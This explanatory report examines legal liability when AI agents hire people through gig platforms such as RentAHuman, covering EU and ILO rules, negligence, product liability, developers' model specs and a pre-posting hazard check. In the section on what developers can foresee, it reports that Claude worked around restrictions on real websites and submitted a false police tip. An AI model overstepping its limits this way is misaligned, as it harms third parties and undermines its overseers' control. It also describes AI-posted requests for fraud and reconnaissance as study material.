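The Platform Work Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2831, requires each member state to write into its own law certain rules concerning people who find work through apps and websites. About 43 million people in the EU find work this way, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). National governments adopted the directive on 14 October 2024. None voted against it, and only Germany abstained (Thoughts of European, *Zero for 27*, 2026).

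The directive applies to work done in the EU, wherever the platform is based, so RentAHuman's location in San Francisco does not exempt it. But a company is a "digital labour platform" only if its service meets all four of these conditions.

| Condition | RentAHuman |
|---|---|
| The company provides the service at least partly at a distance, by electronic means | Yes |
| It does so at the request of the person who receives the service | Yes, the hirer asks for someone |
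| Organising individuals' paid work is a necessary and essential part of it | Unclear; it holds payments and settles disputes, but the directive's preamble leaves out sites that merely display offers or requests |
| It uses automated systems to monitor workers, or to take or support decisions that significantly affect them | Unclear; its automatic release of payment may count, but the hirer's own AI agent often makes the important choices |

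Some principals could meet these conditions themselves. Suppose a company takes orders for photographs of shop fronts, and its AI agent finds, instructs and pays a local photographer for each one. Customers request the service, paid work by individuals is essential to it, and software decides who gets the job. The directory company differs because it wants the picture of the bakery for its own use, not to fill a customer's order.

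If the facts indicate that a platform directs and controls the work, the law must presume that it employs the worker. To rebut this presumption, the platform must prove that it does not. National law, collective agreements and practice define direction and control, taking into account the EU Court of Justice's rulings. States need not apply the presumption in tax, criminal or social security proceedings, so a worker could win employee status in a wage dispute and still have to argue separately for public accident insurance.

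The presumption concerns the contract between the worker and the platform, so it does not cover a principal whose AI agent gives orders through somebody else's marketplace, even if that principal controls every step. Subcontracting creates a similar difficulty. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) discusses food delivery in Germany, where platforms use subcontracted labour, and supports a suggestion from the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the German states, that platforms should have to employ riders directly. The directive requires equivalent protection for people who work through an intermediary, but each member state decides how to provide it.

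The rules on human oversight protect self-employed workers as well as employees. A platform must have enough trained staff to oversee its automated systems, with the authority to override them, and must evaluate the systems' effects at least every two years. Only a human may suspend or close a worker's account. A worker can ask for a review of a decision such as a refusal to pay, and the platform must reply within two weeks. Y Combinator's *RentAHuman* lists a team of three, which would struggle to meet these requirements for hundreds of thousands of people.

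The directive's safety duties are narrower because they protect only employees, including those the law presumes to be employees. A platform must assess whether its automated systems could cause accidents, stress or physical strain, and must take preventive measures. It may not use these systems in ways that put undue pressure on workers, and it must provide a channel for reporting violence and harassment. Australian law, by contrast, protects couriers regardless of employment status.

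The directive also does not clearly settle whether a platform must oversee a hirer's AI agent, and courts have not had time to decide. If the agent sends a reluctant worker ten messages in a day, the platform can argue that it has no duty to oversee software it does not operate. The worker can reply that the messages pass through the platform's own chat.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*, reports that the other 23 missed it. Simet and Bacciarelli had named three of the four, Italy, Slovakia and Estonia, the day before the deadline. The fourth appears to be Lithuania, which is tagged with the other three on Haász's article (2026), *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*. About half of the 23 were debating bills.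 France was still drafting one, and in Germany the Bundesrat was calling on the government to present a draft.

If a country has not written an EU directive into national law, a worker there generally cannot enforce it against a private company. National judges must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the European Commission can take a government that misses the deadline to court. For now, workers in most of the EU depend on older national rules. Spanish law, for instance, has presumed since 2021 that couriers are employees of a platform that manages their deliveries by algorithm. The worker who brought David his Pepsi in Barcelona could try to rely on this rule, but it would be hard to show that RentAHuman managed the delivery.

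### An international convention on platform work

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards, has been preparing global rules. At its annual conference in June 2025, governments, employers and unions decided to aim for a binding convention with a non-binding recommendation, and scheduled the final negotiation for June 2026.

The ILO's 2025 conclusions covered companies that organise or facilitate paid work through automated systems, and included self-employed workers. The word "facilitate" would cover a marketplace such as RentAHuman more easily than the EU definition does. But an ILO convention binds only countries that ratify it, and normally comes into force 12 months after the second ratification, so no text adopted in June 2026 could have bound anyone by December. A hirer should check the final wording and the ratifications in Normlex,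 the ILO's database of standards, before relying on such a text.

### A study of 303 tasks

On 20 February 2026, about two weeks after RentAHuman launched, Mehta and Deshkumar downloaded all 303 publicly visible tasks. The platform gives each account an identifier that depends on how the poster connects, so they could separate tasks posted through the website from those posted by software. Software had posted 99 of the tasks, 47 through the MCP server and 52 through the ordinary API.

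A worker could not have known this, because the platform labelled 300 of the 303 posters as human, including all of the 99. Those 99 may not all have been AI agents, since a person can also post through the API. The count would also have missed automated posting through an ordinary web browser. But the platform had information about the poster's connection, and the label it showed workers did not help them.

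Some of the tasks appeared to be requests for help with fraud, impersonation or social media manipulation. Two researchers independently labelled every task and agreed closely on which ones raised a security concern. They defined the category broadly and included the Pepsi delivery in Barcelona as a form of reconnaissance.

They then wrote seven simple screening rules, which looked for signs such as requests to move the conversation off the platform. The rules flagged 52 tasks, and the researchers judged 51 of these to be abuse. This result may overstate the rules' accuracy, because the researchers tested them on the same tasks they had already read and labelled. When the rules flagged two borderline tasks, the researchers re-examined them and added them to the abuse count. They also left obvious tests and spam out of the count of false alarms. The six kinds of abuse they describe add up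 to only 35 cases, which is hard to reconcile with the total of 51.

A better test would run the same rules on later listings the researchers hadn't seen. Still, the result makes it plausible that a platform could catch crude abuse with little effort, since many of these posters didn't try to hide what they wanted. It is much weaker evidence about physical safety, because none of the seven rules covered traffic, heights or bad weather. A request to photograph a bakery from a traffic island would probably have passed.

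Mehta and Deshkumar also found signs of unpaid work. Of the 37 tasks marked as completed, 35 had no worker recorded. One of the researchers applied for a job to follow an Instagram page, followed it, and sent a screenshot as proof. Nobody accepted the application or paid for the work.

The researchers call this practice "engage-then-ghost" and suspect it is widespread. Their evidence is thin, because they tested only one job and a requester may mark a task as completed simply to take it down. Still, a hirer could clearly get what they wanted from an applicant without hiring them. Applicants also had poor odds of being chosen. The tasks had room for 12,049 workers, but only 295 places, about 2.4 per cent, were filled.

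More than half of the tasks dated from the launch week, so these proportions may not be typical of the site today.

### What RentAHuman has changed since

In February, almost none of the posters on RentAHuman were labeled as AI agents. YeckehZaare's audit found that some listings carried such a label by the end of May. Nobody verifies these labels.

According to a May copy of the MCP server guide on Pkg Stats, an account must also pass verification before it can create additional API keys, and it can have at most ten active keys. API Evangelist's *Rentahuman* (2026) reports that by July the platform had published nine rate limits and offered controls on how much an AI agent can spend. Some of these features may already have existed in February.

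The platform can evidently apply a screening rule to every new account. When JURIST's commentator signed up from Iran, he received a message that the site's tasks were not available in his country. Such rules can be crude, and he objects that they exclude many people whom no law requires a company to exclude.

Screening hirers is harder because an AI agent can still open an account by itself. A single installation can also create several identities, each with its own cryptographic key. A key shows that the same software has come back, but not who runs it.

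One feature may make unpaid work more likely. According to the guide, people upload their files immediately for some photo and video tasks instead of writing an application. If the directory company used this setting, the photographer would walk to the bakery and take the picture before anyone had agreed to hire them. If a van hit them on the way, the company might argue that no contract existed. The lack of a contract would not defeat a negligence claim, but it would make an employment claim much harder.

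It appears that nobody has repeated the February study, so it is unclear whether RentAHuman now checks listings before they go up.

### Checks that only a platform can make

A platform can't easily detect a wet floor in a warehouse, but the hirer may know about it and the worker can see it. Other dangers show up only in the records of many jobs, which the platform usually holds.

| Check | Why it falls to the platform |
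|---|---|
| Link jobs posted by the same account, cardholder or template | Each worker sees one job, and one hirer may use several accounts |
| Confirm who is behind an account and keep the record | The worker may see only a display name that the hirer can change |
| Show whether a job came through the website, the API or the MCP server | The platform's own server records the connection |
| Combine safety reports about the same hirer or address | A worker usually doesn't know who went there before |
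| Require a hirer to pay for work or formally reject it before closing a job | The platform controls both the payment and the job's status |

Linking jobs is the most important of these. A hirer could divide a harmful plan into innocent-looking errands and give each to a different worker, so that no worker could discover the plan, however careful they were. Mehta and Deshkumar found an account that had posted 20 tasks under three display names, typically 28 seconds apart, so even simple comparisons between jobs can reveal activity worth reviewing.

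The same check can prevent ordinary accidents. Suppose the directory company's AI agent tells 500 photographers each to stand directly opposite a different shop, and three of them, in different towns, report that a vehicle nearly hit them. None of the three knows about the others. The company should notice the pattern if somebody reads its AI agent's messages, but perhaps nobody does. The platform can compare the reports, see that all three jobs used the same wording, and pause the other 497.

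Rival services show that some of these checks are practical. The operators of RentHuman, a Russian marketplace with a very similar name, approve each API key by hand, usually within a day. According to the humanpages installation guide, Human Pages limits an AI agent to 15 jobs a day, although verification is optional and does not affect the limit. Toloka's *Guidelines for posting compliant tasks* require anyone collecting data through its platform to name the real organisation behind the collection and state its purpose.

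Identity checks deter some honest hirers and give the platform more personal data to protect. A filter will also block harmless jobs, as the Iranian lawyer's experience suggests. A platform could reduce these problems by checking a hirer's identity only when a job sends someone to a physical address, and by having a person review flagged jobs instead of rejecting them automatically.

In a negligence claim, courts weigh the burden of a precaution against the risk. Mehta and Deshkumar counted roughly 10 to 15 new tasks a day on RentAHuman after the launch week. At three minutes each, one employee could have read all of them in under an hour. The site may be busier now, but software can sort the listings first. If an American court found that RentAHuman owed its workers a duty, the company would have trouble arguing that reading the listings was too great a burden. It could still invoke section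 230 against any claim about the listings' wording.

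## What the developer of the model or agent owes

Section 230 probably gives the companies that made the AI agent less protection than it gives RentAHuman, because it covers content that somebody else supplied, and these companies' own software wrote the words "stand directly opposite". American courts have not settled the point, so the photographer with the broken leg would still have to expect the companies to use Section 230 as a defence.

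The photographer must also show whether the careless decision was part of developing the model or building the agent, even if one company did both. The developer makes a general model that millions of people use to write poems, code and emails, while the agent builder writes the AI agent's standing instructions and chooses what information it receives before each step.

### Negligence in design, testing and warning

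| What went wrong in the bakery job | Who could most easily have prevented it |
|---|---|
| The model often suggests standing in the road when someone wants a wide view | The developer, by testing and retraining the model |
| The AI agent lost track of the customer's ban on roadside jobs | The agent builder, by storing the ban outside the model's working memory |
| The AI agent posted the job without asking about traffic | The agent builder, by adding a check before posting |
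| The customer switched that check off | The directory company |

In *Donoghue v Stevenson*, the ginger beer case, Lord Atkin limited the manufacturer's duty to products that reach the consumer with no reasonable possibility of intermediate examination. The bottle was sealed and opaque, so nobody could have looked inside. A developer can argue that an AI model is unlike a sealed bottle, because the agent builder can test it and the principal can read every listing. The agent builder will have trouble making this argument if it advertises that its AI agent works without supervision.

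How much the developer can foresee depends on what it sells. A company that licenses only a model knows only that some customers will use it to direct people. Anthropic offers a Taskrabbit connector, so it can foresee that Claude will help send handymen to strangers' homes.

A design is negligent if a reasonable company would have built the product differently. Suppose an agent builder's customers post a million jobs a year, each with an expected loss of 5 dollars, as in the bakery example. A check for traffic, heights and weather costs 2 cents per posting, or 20,000 dollars a year. If the check prevents only a tenth of the losses, it saves 500,000 dollars a year, so the builder would struggle to justify leaving it out.

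An AI agent can answer the same request differently each time, and the developer's testing has to allow for this. If the agent writes an unsafe listing once in 200 attempts, a developer who runs 20 trials will miss the problem about nine times in ten. The developer would need about 600 trials for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

A warning in the product's manual that the AI agent cannot see the site is useful to the directory company, but not to the photographer, who never reads the manual. The agent's developer can solve this by making the agent repeat the warning in every job description.

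Herbosch (2025) argues in *Liability for AI Agents* that existing tort law can handle AI agents with a few adjustments. He compares the difficulty of proving causation to that in medical malpractice cases, where a patient may never know whether better treatment would have helped. He also distinguishes people who choose to rely on AI from people exposed to it without their knowledge, such as a patient whose hospital uses it. A worker hired by an AI agent is closer to that patient, because the worker had no say in which agent the principal bought.

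### What developers can now foresee

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published by Anthropic on 9 October 2026, reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Fortune reported that in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site on unsolved murders. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

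Anthropic's report weakens an argument that developers might otherwise use. It is not about hiring or injuries, but an AI agent that can submit a form to the police can also submit one to RentAHuman. Suppose again that the directory company forbade jobs near traffic and tested the restriction, but the AI agent posted one anyway. Before the report, a developer could have called this a freak event. Anthropic can no longer easily say so, and its competitors will find it hard to claim that they hadn't heard of the report.

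A court would judge a model released in 2025 by what its developer knew or should have known then. The report could also help Anthropic in a later case, because it shows that Anthropic investigated the problem and restricted access. It would help less if Anthropic had known about the problem and left a hiring tool unchanged. The Philadelphia police objected that it took two months to detect and report the false tip, and a worker injured during such a delay could argue that the developer should have watched more closely.

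### Product liability in the United States

Product liability depends on a defect in the product, which in American law can be a manufacturing defect, a design defect or an inadequate warning. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a weak spot in one bottle, and the seller is liable no matter how careful it was. Claims about design or warnings are more like negligence claims because they usually require proof that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk.

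Herbosch proposes treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. This would help the photographer a great deal, because the developer would be liable even if it had taken every reasonable precaution. But the comparison is awkward because a manufacturing defect, such as a weak spot in a bottle, affects one item in a batch, whereas inadequate training data affects every copy of the model. Someone would also have to establish what the developer intended, because a manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design.

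The photographer must first persuade a court that the AI agent is a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill after relying on an encyclopedia of wild mushrooms. The Ninth Circuit held that the ideas in a book are not a product. It distinguished earlier cases about aeronautical charts, which courts had treated as products because pilots use them much like a compass.

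A federal judge in Florida drew a similar line in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), which a mother brought after her 14-year-old son, who had used a chatbot app, killed himself. The judge allowed product liability claims about the app's design but not about the ideas expressed in it. The parties later settled.

The bakery listing is more like a chart than the mushroom book in *Winter*, because it tells the photographer where to stand for one job and the photographer has no reason to treat it as an opinion. A claim that the builder left out a location check also concerns the software's design. A claim that the listing contained bad advice is riskier for the plaintiff, because the defendant can invoke *Winter*.

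### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 that did not mention software. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and member states have until that date to write it into national law. An AI agent already on sale by then remains under the old rules. A later update can bring it under the new ones if it changes the product substantially, for instance by creating a hazard that the original risk assessment did not consider.

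The directive treats software as a product, and *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (Pliauskaite, 2024) lists software as a service and AI systems among the products covered. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* confirms that any natural person who suffers damage can claim. A gig worker who never bought the AI agent therefore qualifies, even though Pliauskaite's chart describes the victims as consumers.

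Suppose the bakery is in Lyon and the agent builder released its AI agent in January 2027. The builder is the manufacturer. The developer can be liable too, as the maker of a component, if a defect in the model made the agent defective. The photographer can then claim the whole loss from either company. If the directory company built the agent for its own use, it may count as the manufacturer. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that puts such software into a paid product is liable for it.

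Compensation covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health, so a worker could claim for a diagnosed anxiety disorder as well as for a broken leg. It also covers damage to property, except property used only for work. The photographer could recover the price of a broken phone that they also used privately, but not the price of a camera used only for paid jobs.

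A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires, whether or not the manufacturer was careless. Courts must consider how the company presented the product, how people could reasonably be expected to use it, and how any ability to learn after release affects the product's safety.

It is harder to say whether harmful instructions can be a defect. The directive's preamble excludes information from the definition of a product. In *VI v Krone-Verlag* (2021), an Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader suffered a toxic reaction. The EU Court of Justice held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

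An agent builder will argue that a job description is information in the same way. This argument is weaker for a hiring agent than for a newspaper, because a hiring agent's purpose is to produce instructions. The preamble also states that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes. The better view is therefore that an AI agent which regularly sends people into traffic is defective, even though it causes the harm through words. One bad listing does not by itself make the agent defective, because nobody is entitled to expect perfection.

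The directive makes this easier to prove. Once the photographer has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the builder to disclose relevant evidence, such as logs and test results. If the builder fails to comply, the court must presume a defect. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the photographer need only show that a defect, or its causal link to the injury, is likely. The court must then presume it, though the builder can try to rebut the presumption.

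The manufacturer still has a defence if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence. Anthropic's October report will make the defence harder to use when an AI agent has ignored a restriction. No contract can exclude the manufacturer's liability to the injured person.

### Whether Australian designers' duties cover software

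Australia's model workplace safety law also places duties on anyone whose business designs "plant" that people could reasonably be expected to use at work. Under section 22, the designer must ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that the plant poses no risks to people who use it at a workplace or are nearby. The designer must also arrange suitable testing and pass on information about safe use.

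The Act defines plant as including machinery, equipment, appliances and tools, with their components and anything connected to them. Software that controls a forklift is fairly clearly a component. The printing company's AI agent, which sends messages to a courier with a scooter, is harder to classify. A prosecutor could call it a tool, and the word "including" means the list is not exhaustive. But every example in the definition is a physical object, and courts often interpret general words in such a list by the words around them.

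New South Wales regulated digital work systems by placing duties on the businesses that use them. This suggests that its Parliament did not think the existing duties on designers would be enough, or perhaps did not consider them. Apparently no Australian court has applied section 22 to a stand-alone AI agent, and a builder who sells one in Sydney should treat the duty as possible but unlikely. Enforcement would also be difficult if the builder is in San Francisco.

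### How American law has treated sellers of hiring software

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through companies that used software from Workday. He alleges that the software discriminated against him. Li reports in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* that a California federal court allowed his case against Workday to proceed in July 2024 and approved a nationwide collective action in May 2025. The approval was preliminary, and in granting it the court did not decide whether Workday had discriminated.

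The judge treated the company Workday as a possible legal agent of employers because they had allegedly delegated to it the task of rejecting applicants. Li writes, less exactly, that the court treated the AI system as the agent. A developer whose software chooses the photographer and writes the instructions does something similar to Workday, unlike a company that sells a spreadsheet.

This theory is of little use after an injury. Mobley can sue Workday directly because the federal discrimination statutes define an employer to include its agents, but the Occupational Safety and Health Act has no such wording. The photographer could still argue that the builder took over the principal's hiring and did it carelessly, but that is an ordinary negligence claim.

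Workday is also an exception. In *The HR Software Loophole* (2026), the law professor Elizabeth Tippett finds that vendors of human resources software have escaped liability for almost all the legal harms they helped to cause. Das Acevedo (2026) summarises her explanation in *AI at Work*. Wage and discrimination statutes often do not cover vendors. Federal law makes it hard for an employer that has paid a worker's claim to recover part of the money from the vendor. Workers have no contract with the vendor, and the employer's own contract usually caps what the vendor must pay. Courts reject negligence claims for purely financial harm under the economic loss rule.

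Neither the economic loss rule nor the lack of a contract bars the photographer's claim for a broken leg, because the injury is not purely financial harm. An agent builder that expects immunity because of the software industry's record could be wrong once its product starts sending people to physical places. A worker whom the same agent underpays would still face every obstacle that Tippett describes.

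According to Das Acevedo, Tippett mainly proposes letting employers recover money from vendors in discrimination and wage cases. The Supreme Court would have to reconsider *Northwest Airlines v. Transport Workers Union* (1981), in which it refused to let an employer recover from unions. The proposal would encourage vendors to be more careful, but it would not give the worker a new claim.

### How developers can answer

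A developer's best argument against liability is remoteness. After the model was trained, an agent builder added a hiring tool, a company set a goal, a photographer stepped back and a driver failed to stop. Somebody else's choice does not break the chain of causation if it was foreseeable, but each one makes it harder to say that the developer should have prevented the injury. This argument should usually succeed for a developer that supplies only the model, but it is much weaker for one that sells its own AI agent with a connection to a gig platform.

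The developer has a good defense of misuse if the principal tricked the AI agent into sending someone somewhere dangerous, but not if the principal forgot to mention traffic, because any developer should expect that omission. Under the EU directive, foreseeable use includes misuse that is not unreasonable.

What the developer owes also depends on how much control the principal has. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* describes an internal standard that separates the responsibilities of developers from those of the companies that deploy AI. This division is sensible because only the directory company knows why it wants the photograph and what it has told its AI agent. But a principal can control only the settings that the developer provides. If the product doesn't let the principal review listings before they are posted, the developer can hardly blame the principal for not reviewing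 them.

Contract terms are a developer's least convincing defense against an injured worker's claim. Microsoft's *AI Code of Conduct* bars customers from using its AI services in any way that can harm individuals, including through applications that act autonomously. This term may let Microsoft recover money from a customer who violates it, but it does not bind an injured photographer who never agreed to it. It is also some evidence that Microsoft foresaw the danger. Separately, California's AB 316 prevents a developer from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

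### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft ask of their models

Developers also publish documents describing how their models should behave. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, set out in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Two of them concern people other than the user. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a model should minimise harm by accounting for the foreseeable consequences of its actions, and act with care by attending to the circumstances of those affected. The previous version, *Model Spec* (2025), already aimed to prevent serious harm to "users or others".

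A courier riding through a storm is clearly affected by the model's actions. But Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that OpenAI has moved its rule on controlling side effects to a level at which users can override it. He regrets the change, though an AI analysis he obtained suggested that it makes no practical difference. A firm rule now requires models to treat side effects as real even when a task looks like a test, which could matter if a model mistakes a real hiring for a test.

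Mowshowitz also notes a new rule against getting around restrictions through delegation or indirect action. This rule may be the closest the Spec comes to addressing hiring, because it should stop a model from paying someone to do what the model may not do. It would not stop the model from sending a worker on a permitted but dangerous errand.

Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, puts more weight on Claude's character and judgement. It says Claude should care about the wellbeing of people it is not acting for. Claude might, for example, be honest and considerate towards the other side in a negotiation without representing them. The constitution also says that a good professional does not harm or deceive third parties on a client's behalf. For a courier, this would mean that Claude tells them the weight of the box and takes a complaint about the weather seriously, but the constitution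 does not work through such a case.

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct will guide its models from 2027, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the code has red lines against cyberattacks, mass harm and deception, and that any AI system to which a model delegates work must respect at least the same limits. The delegation rule applies to other AI systems, so it does not protect a person to whom a model delegates work.

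Hennis (2026) points out in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* that Microsoft's draft code covers only its own models, not others it hosts. Under the draft, a model must fail at its task if success would meaningfully violate the code, and tool output has no authority over the model by default. A worker's message that the steps are icy would probably reach the model as tool output, so the worker could not order the AI agent to change the plan, but the model could still take the warning into account.

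None of the three documents appears to contain a rule about hiring or directing people. Each has a general principle from which a careful model could infer that it should ask about the traffic island, but none requires it to.

### Using a published standard in court

*Our approach to the Model Spec* describes OpenAI's Model Spec as containing "public commitments", some of them about training and deployment. Microsoft is more guarded about its draft. Hennis reports that the draft is a "north star", not a guarantee of present performance, and that it does not change anyone's legal obligations.

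An injured worker could still use either document as evidence. American courts often let a claimant show that a company broke its own safety rules, but they do not treat the breach as negligence by itself. A company may set itself a higher standard than the law requires, and holding it liable for falling short would encourage companies to publish no safety rules. Either document is more useful for showing that the developer knew about a risk and thought a precaution was feasible.

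OpenAI acknowledged that its current models do not yet fully reflect its updated Model Spec, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (凤凰网, 2026). This acknowledgment makes it harder to claim that the company misled its customers. However, if OpenAI sold a hiring agent without other safeguards, a worker could cite the acknowledgment as evidence that the company knew its models fell short.

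A behaviour document could also support a product claim. In Europe, a court deciding what safety people are entitled to expect must consider how the manufacturer presented the product. In the United States, a Model Spec could supply the intended design that Herbosch's theory of manufacturing defects needs. Both arguments are new, and a specific rule would support them better than a value such as care. If the Spec required models to ask about conditions at a site before sending anyone there, a worker could use the messages to prove that the model had not asked.

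A developer might hesitate to add such a rule after an accident, for fear of seeming to admit that the old version was unsafe. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence largely removes this risk in American federal courts, because an injured person generally cannot use a later safety improvement to prove that the earlier product was defective or the company negligent.

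## Checking a task for physical danger before posting it

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft do not specifically require their models to ask about a site before sending someone there. The agent builder or the principal therefore has to add that check.

Suppose an insurance company in Ohio wants to know whether hail has damaged the roof of a two-storey house. Its AI agent drafts a job for RentAHuman: "Climb onto the roof and photograph the shingles. One hour, $25." The procedure below describes what should happen before the agent posts the job. Some of its steps come from British and Australian safety law, but the procedure as a whole is a proposal that no country requires an AI agent to follow.

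### Describing the job and listing what nobody knows

The AI agent starts by writing down where the worker will be, what they will physically do, and who else will be there. "Photograph the roof" describes only the result, so a better description is "One person climbs a ladder to a sloping roof about six metres up, walks across it holding a phone, and climbs down. The homeowner may be inside." It should also cover the way in and out, because people often get hurt before they reach what they came to photograph.

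The agent then goes through a fixed list of hazards: falls, vehicles, electricity, machinery, heavy loads, heat and cold, water, chemicals, animals and violence. A fixed list is safer than asking the model whether the job seems dangerous, because its answer can change from one attempt to the next. For the roof job, the worker could slip on wet or loose shingles, the ladder could slide, and a power line may run to the house.

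The agent separately lists what it doesn't know, including how steep the roof is, where the power line runs, and whether the worker owns a ladder. Until someone answers, it should assume the more dangerous answer, because messaging the homeowner takes little effort and a wrong guess could kill someone. It can ignore details that wouldn't affect the decision, such as the colour of the shingles.

British employers already have to do something similar under the Management of Health and Safety at Work Regulations 1999, which require them to assess risks to their employees and to other people affected by their business. American federal law has no general rule requiring companies to assess risks to independent contractors. A written assessment would still help the insurer show that it took care, unless the assessment listed a hazard and the insurer then did nothing about it.

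### Removing the danger before relying on instructions

Safety specialists rank precautions in an order called the hierarchy of controls.

| Level | What it means | On the roof job |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Remove the hazard altogether | Use recent aerial photographs, so that nobody has to go |
| Substitution | Replace the method with a less dangerous one | Photograph the roof from the ground with a camera on a long pole |
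| Engineering controls | Put something physical between the person and the hazard | Scaffolding with guard rails |
| Administrative controls | Change how people work | "Stay away from the edge and don't go up in the rain" |
| Personal protective equipment | Give the worker something to wear | A harness and a helmet |

The levels at the top of the table protect even a worker who is tired, hurried or new to the job, because they don't depend on the worker doing the right thing every time, as the levels at the bottom do. An AI agent can write a page of warnings in a second, so it will tend to choose administrative controls even where a better precaution exists. Equipment can also give false confidence, since a harness doesn't protect someone who has nothing to attach it to.

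The law in some countries requires this order for work at height. Great Britain's Work at Height Regulations 2005 forbid an employer to have people work at height if it is reasonably practicable to do the job safely another way. The rule covers employees, and other people to the extent that the employer controls them. Australia's model safety regulations require a business to ensure that work involving a risk of falling is done on the ground or on a solid construction, so far as is reasonably practicable. If the house were in Leeds or Brisbane and these rules applied to the insurer, the insurer would probably break them by sending someone up when a pole camera would do.

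American federal rules help less. They generally require fall protection for employees from a height of four feet, or six feet in construction, but they exempt some inspections before work starts and after it ends. They do not protect an independent contractor, so in Ohio the worker would have to rely mainly on a negligence claim.

Changing the method can create a new hazard. A long metal pole near a power line could electrocute the person holding it, so the AI agent has to recheck the whole list after every change. It could specify a pole that does not conduct electricity and ask the homeowner which side of the house to avoid. A drone would keep the worker away from the edge and the line, but in the United States anyone who flies one for business needs a remote pilot certificate.

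### Matching the worker to the danger that remains

The next step is to compare what the job still requires with the worker's skills, licences and insurance. Living nearby or having a good rating for an unrelated job, such as delivering flowers, doesn't show that someone can use a ladder. If the job needs a licence, the agent should ask for the licence number and check it with the issuing authority. The insurance certificate should be current and cover the specific activity, because a photography policy may exclude work on roofs.

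The agent should ask for proof of training or insurance only where a remaining hazard calls for it. Someone who walks on a roof needs training in fall protection and insurance that covers the work. Asking for a certificate from someone who stands on the pavement outside a bakery would exclude most applicants without making anybody safer. Choosing a worker carelessly can also make the hirer liable.

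The fee is a useful warning sign. Few trained and insured roofers would make a special trip for $25. An AI agent that offers so little for a climb will mainly attract people who do not know what the job involves or who badly need the money.

### What the roof job costs in expected harm

Roofers had 48.7 fatal injuries per 100,000 full-time workers in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Rate and number of fatal work injuries in selected occupations*. The rate for all American workers was 3.3. The calculation below prices a possible death using the value of a statistical life, which the Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently puts at $14.2 million in 2025 prices. This figure reflects what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to avoid a one-in-100,000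 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one death on average.

| Step | Basis | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A roofer's risk of death in a year | Official rate for 2024 | 48.7 in 100,000 |
| A roofer's risk in an hour | Assumes 2,000 working hours a year | About 1 in 4.1 million |
| An untrained worker's risk in an hour | Assumes ten times a roofer's risk | About 1 in 411,000 |
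| Expected loss from the one-hour job | Risk multiplied by $14.2 million | About $35 |

The expected loss is therefore greater than the worker's fee. Rounder inputs of 50 deaths, a tenfold multiplier and $13 million give about $32, so small changes in the official figures hardly affect the result.

Suppose a pole camera costs $10 per job and takes good enough pictures. A worker using it from the ground might face ten times the average American worker's risk, an expected loss of about $2.30. The insurer can avoid about $32 of expected harm by spending that $10.

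The tenfold multiplier is the weakest part of this calculation because it is a guess. Beginners get hurt more often. *Job tenure and work injuries* (Bena, Giraudo and colleagues, 2013) describes a very long literature that finds higher injury rates among new hires. *Active learning and sector-specific simulations mitigate the first-month injury risk*, a 2026 review, cites a study in Bhutan in which 67 per cent of accidents happened to workers in their first month. Neither source supports a multiplier of ten for someone photographing a roof. But even counting only deaths, the pole camera pays for itself if an untrained worker faces just over three times a roofer's risk.

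The roofers' rate also comes from a job that involves carrying materials and using power tools, which a photographer doesn't do. This difference changes the estimate only slightly, because most roofers who die at work die from falls. Roofing Contractor's *Roofing has second highest workplace fatality rate in the US* reports that 90 of the 105 roofers who died in 2022 fell, slipped or tripped. Counting only those deaths lowers the expected loss from $35 to about $30.

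Time on the roof makes more difference. If the worker is up there for only 15 minutes of the hour, dividing by four gives less than $9, which is below the cost of the pole. But getting on and off the ladder is dangerous however short the visit is, and roofers spend some of their working hours on the ground, so dividing by four probably understates the risk. The calculation also leaves out nonfatal injuries. A one in 50,000 chance of an injury valued at $500,000 would add another $10.

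### The Hand formula and its limits

The comparison between the pole and the fall applies the Hand formula, under which a person should take a precaution when it costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. Learned Hand set out the formula in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor in January 1944 and sank with its cargo of flour. The man in charge of the barge had been ashore for 21 hours. Without putting numbers into the formula, Hand decided that the owner should have had someone on board during the working day, because the harbor was crowded and tugs were constantly moving the barges.

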